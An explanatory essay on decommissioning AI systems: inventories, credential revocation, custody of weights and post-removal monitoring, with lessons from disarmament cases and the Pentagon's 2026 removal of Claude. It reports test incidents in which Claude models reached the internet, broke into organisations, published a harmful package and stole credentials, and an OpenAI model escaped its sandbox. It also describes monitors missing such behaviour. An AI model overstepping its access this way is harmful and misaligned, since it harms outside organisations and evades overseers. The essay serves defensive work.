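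Many observers blame the order for the insurgency that followed, but this is disputed, partly because people disagree about whether an army still existed. *Occupying Iraq* (2009), a history from the research institute RAND, says that it had already "deserted en masse". Bremer makes the same defence in an article that Almendron reposted as *How I Didn’t Dismantle Iraq’s Army*, citing British officials who regarded the demobilization as "a fait accompli" ten days before the order. Pfiffner answers that soldiers had gone home partly because the leaflets told them not to fight. He also quotes Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, as saying that the army's units and structure still existed and that the Americans could have rebuilt from them.

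People also disagree about whether keeping the army would have prevented the insurgency. Pfiffner argues that the order left armed, trained men humiliated and without an income. He also blames an order issued a week earlier, which barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from government work. Because the two orders came so close together, amid widespread looting and the desertion of much of the police, it is hard to isolate the effect of either. The insurgency continued after the monthly payments began, which suggests that lost income does not fully explain it, although the money may have come too late to change anyone's mind. Bremer's defenders say that recalling the old army could have provoked the Shia and Kurdish Iraqis it had once repressed. In *Should history rethink Paul Bremer’s role in the Iraq war?*, Peek describes the usual criticism of Bremer and reopens the question.

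Fewer people defend how the decision was made. Powell was away and nobody consulted him, although RAND's history says that Bush and his main cabinet advisers had been briefed. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official who had reviewed the draft, later wrote that it would have been better to debate the order across the government (quoted by Bay, 2008, in *Historians at War*). He doubted that other agencies would have opposed it, but thought they might have improved how it was written or carried out. A later reconstruction based on memoirs, archives and interviews, republished by Middle East Transparent, found that the officials responsible did not consider the order an especially big decision at the time.

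Two problems with disbanding Iraq's army could also arise when an owner retires an AI system. Soldiers who had left their barracks still had their training and often their weapons, and an agent that nobody uses any more can still have working credentials. The army also did a job that nobody else was ready to take over, so an owner that ends a system at short notice should know who will do its work the next morning. The most common explanation for what went wrong in Iraq, that soldiers went home angry and armed, has no direct counterpart when an owner switches off an AI system.

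### When to stop at once

The opposite mistake is to leave a dangerous system running while staff perfect the plan. A rough calculation can help to compare the two risks. Let h be the expected harm for each day that the system keeps running, T the number of days that planning will take, and C the extra cost of stopping today instead of after those T days. Stopping at once is better when

hT > C.

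Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each day of causing a $10 million loss, planning its exit will take 30 days, and stopping it abruptly would cost an extra $1 million. The expected loss from waiting is $100,000 a day, or $3 million over the 30 days, so the owner should stop it now. If the daily chance were 0.1 percent, the expected loss over the 30 days would be $300,000, and the owner should plan first.

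The weak point of the calculation is h, which the owner usually knows least about. An average is also a poor guide when the worst outcome would be catastrophic or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The owner then has good reason to stop even if the calculation narrowly favours waiting.

The owner can often lower h without stopping everything. If an agent both answers questions about invoices and pays them, the owner can remove its bank access today and leave the rest running while staff work out a plan.

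An immediate stop is easiest to justify when the system may be harming outsiders, the owner doesn't yet know how far the harm has spread, and restarting later would be simple. Anthropic was in this position on 23 July 2026, when its staff began reviewing test records, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. They did not identify the three break-ins until the next day. Waiting for confirmation would have risked another break-in, and stopping took no service away from customers.

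OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was concerned by early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

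The decision is harder when people's safety depends on the system. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations needs a manual fallback before it switches the agent off, unless leaving it on would put patients in greater danger. An owner that stops a system quickly can still take time before deleting anything.

### What the inventory has to list

An owner can stop a model without knowing everything connected to it, but cannot retire the whole system that way. Take an agent that has paid a company's invoices for two years. The company would need to work through the following:

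1. Start with the credentials. Staff should search the company's password stores, its code and the login records of every service the agent might use. Some agents work through an employee's own account, so their activity appears under that person's name.
2. For each credential, record the tools and permissions it gives access to, including those the agent has never used. An agent that has only ever paid small bills may have permission to pay large ones.
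3. Find its memory, including any summaries and search indexes that derive from its notes on suppliers and past disputes.
4. Look for other versions of the model. Someone may have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on the company's own data, and this produces a new set of weights. Backups and test machines may hold more copies.
5. Trace the agents that it started or gave authority to, and any that those agents started in turn. The invoice agent may have set up a second agent to chase late refunds.
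6. List the scheduled jobs. An agent can write an ordinary script that runs at the end of each month, and the script will keep running after the model is gone.
7. Ask suppliers whether their products contain the model. The company's accounting software may send data to it without anyone at the company having chosen that model. The Pentagon needed an inventory of this kind when it set out to remove Claude from military systems in 2026.
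8. Look for what the agent has left in other organisations' systems, such as accounts, files, messages and copies of data.

The credentials come first because they help with the rest. A login record shows which service the agent used, and that service's records may show what the agent did there. The last item is the hardest because the owner cannot search other people's computers.

One of Anthropic's test incidents shows how long that last part of the list can become. Claude Mythos 5 opened an email account and an account with a public software repository, then published a harmful package there. The repository's security systems removed the package after about an hour, and 15 outside computers ran it. The model also copied login details from a security company and used them to get into that company's database. An inventory for this test run would have to cover the accounts, the package, the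 15 computers, the stolen login details and where the model had sent them.

No outsider had reported the problem. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An owner that relies on complaints to find problems may not learn of them for a long time.

Anthropic's own search was also incomplete. It covered 141,006 test runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for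 review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Agents without owners

Every entry in the inventory needs the name of someone responsible for it. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to produce a weekly sales report and then changes jobs. The agent keeps running, its error messages go to an unread mailbox, and colleagues hesitate to switch it off because they don't know who uses the report. Over several years, a large company could accumulate many such agents, each with credentials that nobody reviews.

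Security specialists knew this problem from ordinary software before AI agents became common. In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, listed the ten main risks from "non-human identities", meaning accounts and keys that belong to programs rather than people. Improper offboarding, the failure to remove such accounts once nobody needs them, is first on the list.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for an inventory of AI systems, procedures to decommission them without creating new risks, and clear responsibility for deactivating a system that does not work as intended. Its playbook suggests that a decommissioning policy should account for other systems that depend on the one being retired, data retention rules, and the needs of possible future investigations.

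These are sensible aims, but both documents leave much of the detail to the organisation. A company could adopt a decommissioning policy that satisfies NIST's wording and still have no list of the agents it covers. It would do better to require a named owner before an agent gets its first credential, and to have each credential expire unless someone renews it. An agent whose owner has left would then lose its access unless someone else renewed the credential.

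### Liberia's register of fighters

A register can also be wrong because it contains too much. After Liberia's civil war ended in August 2003, the UN mission planned for about 38,000 fighters. When it opened its first disarmament camp that December, far more people came than the camp could handle. Fighters rioted in and around the capital, Monrovia, and the UN suspended the programme until April 2004.

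By the time disarmament finished in late 2004, more than 100,000 people had enrolled, over two and a half times as many as the UN had expected. They had handed in only about 28,000 weapons, roughly one for every four people.

The enrolment rules explain part of the gap. A fighter could qualify by handing in ammunition instead of a gun, and women and children associated with the armed groups did not need to bring a weapon. Participants received $300 in cash, a large sum in Liberia at the time, which gave people who had never fought a reason to enrol. Some commanders gave weapons or ammunition to civilians in return for a share of the money.

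The two totals cannot show how much of the gap came from false claims. The first estimate may have been too low, and fighters may have hidden guns or taken them across a border. These possibilities need different responses, because a programme full of civilians wastes money, while hidden guns could restart the war. Sierra Leone's registration rules may instead have shut out real fighters.

An inventory of credentials may list thousands of keys that stopped working years ago and also leave out one that still opens the payment system. Staff can test the listed keys and remove those that no longer work. But if a department loses its AI tools as soon as it declares them, some of its staff will keep quiet, so the owner should decide what will replace a tool before asking who has one.

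### Estimating what the inventory missed

An owner can estimate how many items a search has missed by running two separate searches and comparing the results. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that one scan finds 400 credentials and another finds 300, and that 240 appear in both. The second scan found 240 of the 400 credentials on the first list, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all the credentials that exist, then its 300 finds are 60 percent of the total, which must be 500. In general, if the scans find n₁ and n₂ items with m in common, the estimated total is

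N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

Together the scans found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different credentials, so about 40 remain unseen. Allowing for chance alone, a standard 95 percent range for the total is about 482 to 518, which leaves between 22 and 58 unseen.

The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that a credential found by the first scan is as likely as any other to be found by the second. In practice this assumption often fails. Suppose the company has 600 credentials, and 100 of them are on employees' laptops, which neither scan covers. The scans could still produce the figures above, because they are independent for the other 500. The estimate would still be 500, but 140 credentials would be unseen, not 40. When both scans tend to miss the same credentials, the estimate is too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high.

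The estimate can also be too high. If one scan mostly covers the company's cloud services and the other mostly covers its offices, the overlap will be small even if the two scans together miss few credentials. An overlap of 120 instead of 240 would double the estimate to 1,000. The overlap will also be too small if the scans record one credential under two names and staff fail to match them. Credentials created between the scans will also distort the result, so the owner should stop issuing new ones until both scans are complete.

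The best protection is to use searches that are likely to fail in different ways. One could search stored files and code for keys, while the other could check the login records of the services that accept those keys. Two AI tools that read the same logs would be a poor choice. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on its incident records, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Another tool that relied on the same reasoning could easily make the same error.

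Staff can also hide some test credentials before a scan and count how many the scan finds. If it finds only 12 of 20, it is missing many real credentials too, at least of the kind that staff thought to hide.

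## Removing access, verifying the removal and watching for return

Once an owner has listed what an AI system can reach, staff can start removing that access. Doing so too early cuts off people who still need the service, but waiting too long gives the system, or someone using it, time to gain new access.

### The order of work

For a planned retirement, such as that of the invoice-paying agent in the previous section, a sensible order is:

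1. Get the successor ready. The company needs a tested replacement, which may be another system or people with a manual procedure. Otherwise staff are likely to switch the old agent back on after the first missed payment.
2. Freeze new permissions. Nobody should give the agent new credentials or tools, or let it delegate authority to other agents. Without a freeze, the inventory goes out of date while staff work through it.
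3. Revoke the most dangerous access first. If the agent can create accounts, that permission should go before any other, because the agent could use it to undo every later step. The power to make payments comes next. Permission to read old invoices can wait.
4. Stop running jobs, including scheduled scripts and any agents that the invoice agent started. A job that began before the revocation may carry on with access it already has.
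5. Replace shared secrets. If the agent used the same password as several other programs, staff cannot simply cancel it. They have to issue a new one to every user except the agent, which engineers call rotating the secret.
6. Secure the weights, by deleting them or moving every copy to one guarded store. A company that rents a model from its developer has no weights to secure and can skip this step.
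7. Test the result. Staff should try the old credentials and confirm that they fail, then run a full month of payments without the old agent.

In an emergency the owner would start at the third step and do the first two as soon as possible afterwards.

Staff can suspend a credential before they delete it. Okta's *The non-human identity lifecycle*, a guide from a company that sells login software, recommends a 24-hour quarantine, which it calls a "brownout". Anything that uses the credential during that time will fail, while staff can still restore the credential. A day is too short for the invoice agent because a script that runs at the end of each month would probably not run during the quarantine. The agent's credential should stay suspended for at least one full accounting cycle.

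### Why a disabled account can still have access

Disabling an account often does not end its access at once. When a program logs in, a central login service checks its account and issues an access token, a digital pass that other services accept for a limited time. Those services trust the token until it needs renewing, even if someone has disabled the account in the meantime, as Graslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*.

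Access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, last an hour by default, according to Microsoft. The program also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Entra ID rechecks whether the account still has permission only during this exchange. If an agent receives an access token at 9:59 and staff disable its account at 10:00, the agent may be able to keep working until 10:59 and make many payments in that time.

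Removing access can take even longer if a company keeps its master list of accounts on its own servers. IBM warns that a change there reaches Entra ID only the next time the two systems synchronize. Microsoft describes how an application may also issue its own session token after the first login, and staff then have to end that session separately.

IBM recommends a policy that blocks the account from every cloud application, and says this also stops tokens already issued from working. Graslie's description suggests that this will not always work, since by default Entra ID applies such policies only when a program requests a new token. Microsoft is introducing a faster method, continuous access evaluation, which notifies a service almost immediately when an account loses its permission. For the most dangerous access, the owner should also block the agent at the other end, for example by telling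 the bank to refuse its payments. Staff should repeat their tests after the longest-lived token has expired, because a test in the first hour may find access that is about to end anyway.

### Knight Capital's retired code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but the failure is an example of an incomplete retirement. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

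The old program, Power Peg, split a customer's large order into many small ones and sent them to the stock market. A counter tracked the shares traded and stopped the program once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the system, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

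When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, and in about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares that no customer had ordered.

Knight had some warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders.

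Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and started to run there too. Engineers often respond to a faulty update by restoring the previous version, but here the previous version contained the fault.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have prevented the loss. It also criticized Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a disaster exercise, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others had similar weaknesses.

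An AI agent could come back in much the same way if engineers restored a server from a backup made before the agent was retired. The agent's owner should therefore remove it from the backups that staff use for repairs, and give its successor new account names and settings. Someone who did not do the removal should then check every machine.

### Northern Ireland: witnesses and a secret inventory

Knight could have inspected its own servers. Verifying a removal is harder when the party giving something up also controls the evidence, as an armed group usually does. Northern Ireland and Nepal dealt with this problem differently.

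In September 2005 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, gave up what it said were all its weapons. A three-member international commission under John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, oversaw the process. In a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *IICD report*, the commission said it had seen the IRA put "very large quantities of arms" beyond use, which by law meant making them permanently inaccessible or unusable. Two clergymen, the Methodist minister Harold Good and the Catholic priest Alec Reid, also watched.

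The commission then had to judge whether the IRA had kept anything back. British and Irish security forces had given the commission estimates of the IRA's arsenal, with a range for each type of weapon, and its own count was consistent with them. CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) records de Chastelain's other reasons for confidence. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many sizes, which suggested that the IRA had gathered it from scattered hiding places. When the commission asked, the IRA also said that this was everything, and the commission believed it. De Chastelain accepted that someone might still find IRA weapons in a field years later.

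The public had to rely on the witnesses. The IRA refused to allow photographs because it did not want to appear to surrender, and de Chastelain would not reveal the method or the numbers. He thought the IRA would not have disarmed at all without confidentiality. But the secrecy made the process somewhat less credible to the people it most needed to reassure. In *Statement by Ian Paisley* (2005), the leader of the Democratic Unionist Party complained about the lack of information and questioned the clergymen's independence. The following January the commission had to issue another report, on allegations that the IRA had kept some weapons, according to CAIN's list of the commission's publications.

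De Chastelain said in 2005 that the two governments would receive the inventory when the commission finished its work, but they never did. Paterson told the British Parliament in 2011, in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, that the commissioners feared the details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and discourage people from handing in weapons that turned up later. The US State Department now holds the records.

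### Nepal: locked containers

When Nepal's Maoist rebels made peace with the government in 2006, they locked up their weapons instead of destroying them, and kept the keys. The terms are in the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), from the PA-X database of peace agreements.

Nepal's Maoist rebels stored their weapons in containers at seven camps. The United Nations supplied one lock for each container, and the camp's commander held the key. A camera monitored the site day and night, and a device on each door recorded every opening. If anyone opened a door without first switching off the alarm, sirens sounded in both the UN's office and the commander's. UN monitors also made unannounced inspections. The Nepal Army locked up an equal number of its own weapons on similar terms and kept the rest in its barracks.

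This arrangement eased the commitment problem that Walter describes. If the government had broken its promises, the Maoists could have taken their weapons back, but the alarm would have alerted everyone.

The list of weapons was more open than in Northern Ireland. The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons, with 2,855 in the containers, 524 for guarding the camps and 96 for protecting Maoist leaders (UN News, *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*). The list could still have been incomplete. UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* describes reports of weapons and fighters outside the camps, which the Maoist leadership denied. The UN mission could investigate such reports but could not compel anyone to obey, because it had no "enforcement mandate or a control role" (UN Information Centre Nepal, *Press Statement On UNMIN's Arms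 Monitoring Mandate*, 2009).

The monitors also left before the weapons were removed. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, a year-by-year record of the peace process, shows that the UN mission ended in January 2011 and a Nepali committee took over. That spring, a rival party demanded that the Maoists hand over the keys, and they refused. They agreed in September, after one of their leaders had become prime minister. Even then, commanders at one of the seven camps kept their keys because they had received no formal order, according to myRepublica's *Keys handed over in six cantonments*. The army took control of the weapons in April 2012.

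The agreement lasted more than five years without a return to war, but the locks may have contributed little to that, because the Maoists won the 2008 election and had much to lose by fighting again.

### Who should hold the keys to stored weights

The owner of a model's weights faces the same choice between destroying them and keeping them in custody, a step that can be reversed. Custody is usually the better first step, unless theft would be very dangerous and the owner has nothing left to learn from the model. A developer that has promised to preserve a model's weights, as Anthropic has, must choose custody.

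In Nepal, the disarming group kept the keys to its stored weapons because it needed reassurance. With stored model weights, the main worry is instead that a thief, or staff who miss the old model, will start it again. The team that ran the model should therefore not be able to unlock the weights alone.

The owner can encrypt the weights and divide the key needed to read them among several people. In a common method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. With a more complicated curve, the owner can require any three of five holders to combine their points. The weights can then still be recovered if two holders lose their points, and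 a thief would need the help of three holders. At least one holder should be outside the company, such as an auditor, and the owner should decide in advance who will take over if that holder closes or withdraws.

Nepal's alarm would need changes to work for model weights. Inspectors can discover a missing rifle by counting the rifles again, but they would miss a copied model this way because the original stays in place. The alarm therefore has to go off whenever anyone reads the file. Once the holders have unlocked the weights, whoever controls the computer could keep a full copy, so any later study of the model should take place on an isolated machine.

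### Why deletion is hard to prove

An owner can easily prove that it has a file, but it can't easily prove that it has no other copies. Witnesses who watch engineers erase a disk learn nothing about copies elsewhere, and some storage systems keep earlier versions of a file after a user deletes it.

Engineers can search for copies of a model by computing a short fingerprint of its weights file, called a hash, and looking for other files with the same hash. This helps, but it finds only exact copies. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, so the search misses copies that have been fine-tuned or converted to a smaller format.

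An owner can make a stronger case that a model's weights are gone if it prepares early. If it has only ever stored the weights encrypted, with the key inside a secure device, it can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy useless at once, including copies it has forgotten. This fails if anyone ever saved an unencrypted copy of the weights or a second copy of the key.

Network records can help investigators check how many copies of a model exist, much as security forces' estimates helped inspectors check disarmament in Northern Ireland. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, and a transfer of that size should be visible in the logs. Investigators could compare the number of large transfers with the number of copies the owner has declared. The comparison covers only the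 networks and dates in the logs, and someone could hide a copy by sending it slowly in small pieces.

An honest owner can usually say only that it deleted every copy it knew of, and explain how it searched and who checked. Publishing as much of that evidence as security allows helps. Without it, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a system has been removed at all. Press reports already conflict over Claude's place in Maven, a US military targeting system.

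### How many credentials to test

Revoked credentials are easier to check than deleted files because staff can try each one to see whether it still works, but a large company may have thousands. Okta, which sells security software, estimates that accounts and keys used by programs outnumber human users by 50 to 1 in an average large company. GitGuardian, another security software vendor, says the ratio can reach 100 to 1.

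Suppose a company has revoked 5,000 credentials. Staff pick 300 at random, test them and find that none works. If D of the 5,000 are in fact still live, the chance that the sample misses all of them is roughly

(1 − 300/5,000)^D = 0.94^D.

This chance falls to 5 percent when D is a little under 50. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, nearly 50 credentials could still be live even if 300 tests find none, and one of them could be the key to the payment system.

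Ruling out smaller numbers takes far more tests:

| To rule out this many live credentials or more | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 1,290 |
| 5 | about 2,250 |
| 1 | 4,750 |

Testing every credential is usually better than sampling, because a script that tests one a second would finish all 5,000 in under an hour and a half. Sampling makes sense when each test takes a lot of work, for instance because a supplier has to take part. Even then, staff should test every credential that gives access to money or personal data or can be used to create accounts, and sample only the rest.

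A test can also wrongly show that access has been removed. If a firewall blocks the testing machine, for example, every credential will seem to have been revoked. Staff can catch this error by including a few credentials they know are live and checking that the test reports them as working.

Testing the credentials on a list, whether all of them or a sample, doesn't cover any that are missing from it. In the previous section's example, testing all 460 credentials that the two scans found would leave the 40 or so they missed untested. One safeguard is to suspend any credential that nobody has used for a set period, such as 30 days, as Okta recommends. This can catch credentials missing from the list, but only if the login system has a record of them, and it won't catch one that the old agent is still using.

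### Where armed groups re-form

Even complete disarmament may not last. The political scientist Sarah Daly studied 37 Colombian militia groups that signed peace accords with the government in the 2000s. About half returned to organized violence within five years, re-enlisting their fighters and reviving their chains of command (Daly, *Will Peace with the FARC End Violence in Colombia?*, HuffPost, 2016).

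Daly's *Organized Violence after Civil War* finds that whether an armed group returned depended mainly on where it had recruited. If a militia had recruited in the area where it fought, its members mostly stayed there after the war, close to one another and to their old commanders. If it had brought in fighters from elsewhere, they scattered and the group fell apart. Access to weapons does not explain the difference, since almost all the groups could get them.

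*Bankruptcy, Guns or Campaigns* (Daly, 2011), the thesis that led to the book, gives an example of each. A former member of the Bloque Elmer Cárdenas, a local group, kept his radio and kept reporting daily to his old commander, who also found him work. When a rearmed faction from a neighbouring militia moved into the area two years later, the commander called him back to war. The Bloque Catatumbo, by contrast, had recruited many of its men far from the Venezuelan border region where it fought. Its 1,434 fighters dispersed and the group dissolved, but rearmed factions, criminal gangs and drug traffickers moved into its former territory.

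Groups that stayed together did not always return to violence. Where neighbouring groups were all local, they kept their relative strength and tended to stay at peace. The danger arose where a local group neighboured a non-local one, because demobilization weakened one much more than the other and neither could be sure by how much. According to the Kellogg Institute, where Daly was a fellow, local groups in this position tended to return in force, while non-local groups that rearmed did so weakly. She therefore advises governments either to break up all the units equally and "immediately state-build in the territories", or to leave them all equally intact.

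The evidence comes mainly from one country and a few dozen groups. Militias also did not choose at random where to recruit, so local and non-local groups may have differed in other ways that affected what they did later.

The most useful idea in this research for AI systems is that connections can outlast the means to act. Revoking credentials is like collecting rifles, because people can get new ones. The people who built the old agent may still know how to set it up again, other agents may still send it tasks, and its notes may still be on a shared drive. The old system is most likely to return where staff relied on it heavily and its successor does the job badly. Uneven removal can also cause trouble. If the sales department loses an agent that marketing keeps, salespeople may borrow their colleagues' access. This parallel with Colombia's militias is loose, because the salespeople would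 be acting out of convenience rather than fear.

### Monitoring after removal

Staff should keep monitoring a credential after they revoke it and investigate any attempt to use it, because nothing should be using it any more. The cause may be a forgotten script, an employee with an old password, a thief or a copy of the agent that is still running. Staff can start with the machine that made the attempt, which the login record should show. They should also watch for attempts to read the stored weights and for tasks that other agents send to the retired one.

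This monitoring may have to continue for years. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a finding by GitGuardian that 64 percent of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026. Both companies sell products that address this problem, but the figure fits the general experience that keys keep working after people forget them.

Each alert needs to reach a particular person. Knight's 97 e-mails went to a group, and nobody acted on them. The owner should name someone with the authority to cut off access without asking permission, and a deputy for when that person is away. If either leaves the company, a successor should take over the same day.

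Monitoring also needs its own budget, because the project that paid for the retirement will end. The owner should schedule one review just after the first month-end and another after a full year, since some jobs run only once a year. At each review, staff can repeat the credential tests and ask the departments that used the old system most whether the successor is good enough. The owner can then decide whether to continue, reduce or stop monitoring.

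It is best to agree in advance on what would reopen the case, while nobody yet has a reason to play down bad news. Reasonable conditions include:

- a revoked credential works, even once;
- someone finds a credential or a copy of the weights that was not in the inventory;
- anyone opens the stored weights without the agreed approvals;
- a supplier that had access to the system reports a break-in;
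- a department asks to have the old system back.

The second condition depends on people being willing to report what they find. Northern Ireland's commissioners kept their inventory secret partly so that groups would not hesitate to hand in weapons found later. An employee who finds an old copy of a model on a laptop may likewise keep quiet about it, or secretly delete it, if reporting it could lead to punishment. The owner should promise not to punish people who report such copies promptly.

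## Removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

In 2026, during a war, the US Department of Defense had to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from its own networks and its suppliers' products. Analysts used Claude to sort intelligence. The department gave itself six months to remove it and says the work took a little over seven. Reports conflict over when Claude was removed from Maven, the targeting system made by the software company Palantir.

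The dispute was about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also said a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting a critical tool. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for suppliers from hostile countries.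 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products the same day.

### Three deadlines

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a memo that gave everyone 180 days, moving the deadline to 2 September. She signed another on 2 April that restarted the 180 days, moving it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) finds the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer describes Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk.

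The extra time did not all reach the people who had to do the work. Each level of the hierarchy wrote its own order before the next level acted:

| Date | Step | Days left before 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Davies signs the second memo | 180 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 131 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory sends a notice to its contractors | 82 |
| 1 August | The laboratory's contractors must report where they use Anthropic's products | 59 |
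| 1 September | The same contractors must have removed them | 28 |

A contractor that first heard on 9 July had 54 days to finish, less than a third of the original 180. The Air Force took seven weeks to produce an order of less than one page, and Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay. The laboratory then set its own deadline four weeks early to leave time for paperwork and contract changes, which was prudent but gave contractors less time.

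Some contractors had received an earlier notice, so 54 days is the worst case. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the March memo gave contracting officers only 30 days to notify contractors. If the April memo kept that rule, every contractor should have heard by early May. An organisation with several layers of management could avoid much of this delay by notifying every layer on the first day and letting each add details later.

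### Priorities, exemptions and suppliers

Davies told officials to begin with the systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This follows the usual rule of removing the most dangerous access first. But a faulty replacement would also do the most harm in those systems, and because they went first, staff had the least time to test their replacements.

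Only Davies could grant an exemption. A unit had to show that the work was critical to its mission, that it directly supported national security operations and that no viable alternative existed. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Giving the decision to one person stopped commands from exempting themselves, but it could also create a backlog of requests. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

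Hegseth's announcement also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon later limited this ban to work on defence contracts, so a company could keep using Claude for civilian clients if it kept the two kinds of work separate.

Contractors had to find Claude themselves, report it on an online form and certify that they had removed it. Many could not easily find it, because it might be inside a product from a company several suppliers down the chain. Because a certificate's accuracy depends on what suppliers tell the contractor, a company could sign a false one without knowing it.

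Turner also gave the example of open-source code that originally came from Anthropic. Such code can run without contacting Claude, so it cannot refuse a soldier's request. It could still contain a security flaw, the kind of danger Davies's memo described. A wide ban catches more of these cases, but staff then spend time on old code instead of live connections to the model.

### Quick to install, slow to rebuild

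Replacing the model was easy. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Replacing everything that staff had built around Claude took longer.

Suppose an analyst has written instructions telling a model to summarise intercepted messages in a fixed format, and another program reads those summaries to update a map. A new model may follow the same instructions slightly differently. If it leaves out a field or writes a date another way, the map could be wrong even though the summary reads well. Somebody has to rewrite the instructions, check the program that reads the output, and retest the whole chain. A large organisation may have thousands of such chains, many of them known only to the person who made them.

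Security reviews added to the delay, because any replacement had to pass them before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff also had to check that the replacement models worked as the military expected, according to Defense One (2026).

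Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried most about the operators. Those who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look, but they may keep checking for the same mistakes after switching to a model that makes different ones. Expert users are most at risk because their methods depend most on what they know about Claude.

A new model could make this problem worse even if it is more accurate. In an invented example, Claude makes 20 errors in every 1,000 reports and operators catch 18, so 2 get through. The new model makes 15, but operators catch only 6 because they are still looking for the kinds of errors Claude made, so 9 get through. Kahn was predicting this effect in March, before anyone could measure it. To test it, the Pentagon could plant errors typical of each model in a sample of reports and count how many the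 operators find.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Claude was already part of the systems the military used for the war. A source familiar with Claude's work there told CBS News that it mainly went through large numbers of intelligence reports, found patterns and summarised what mattered. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI, with a human still involved. He was describing AI in general, so the figure does not measure Claude's share.

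In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, estimated that his department would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat, and he had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon.

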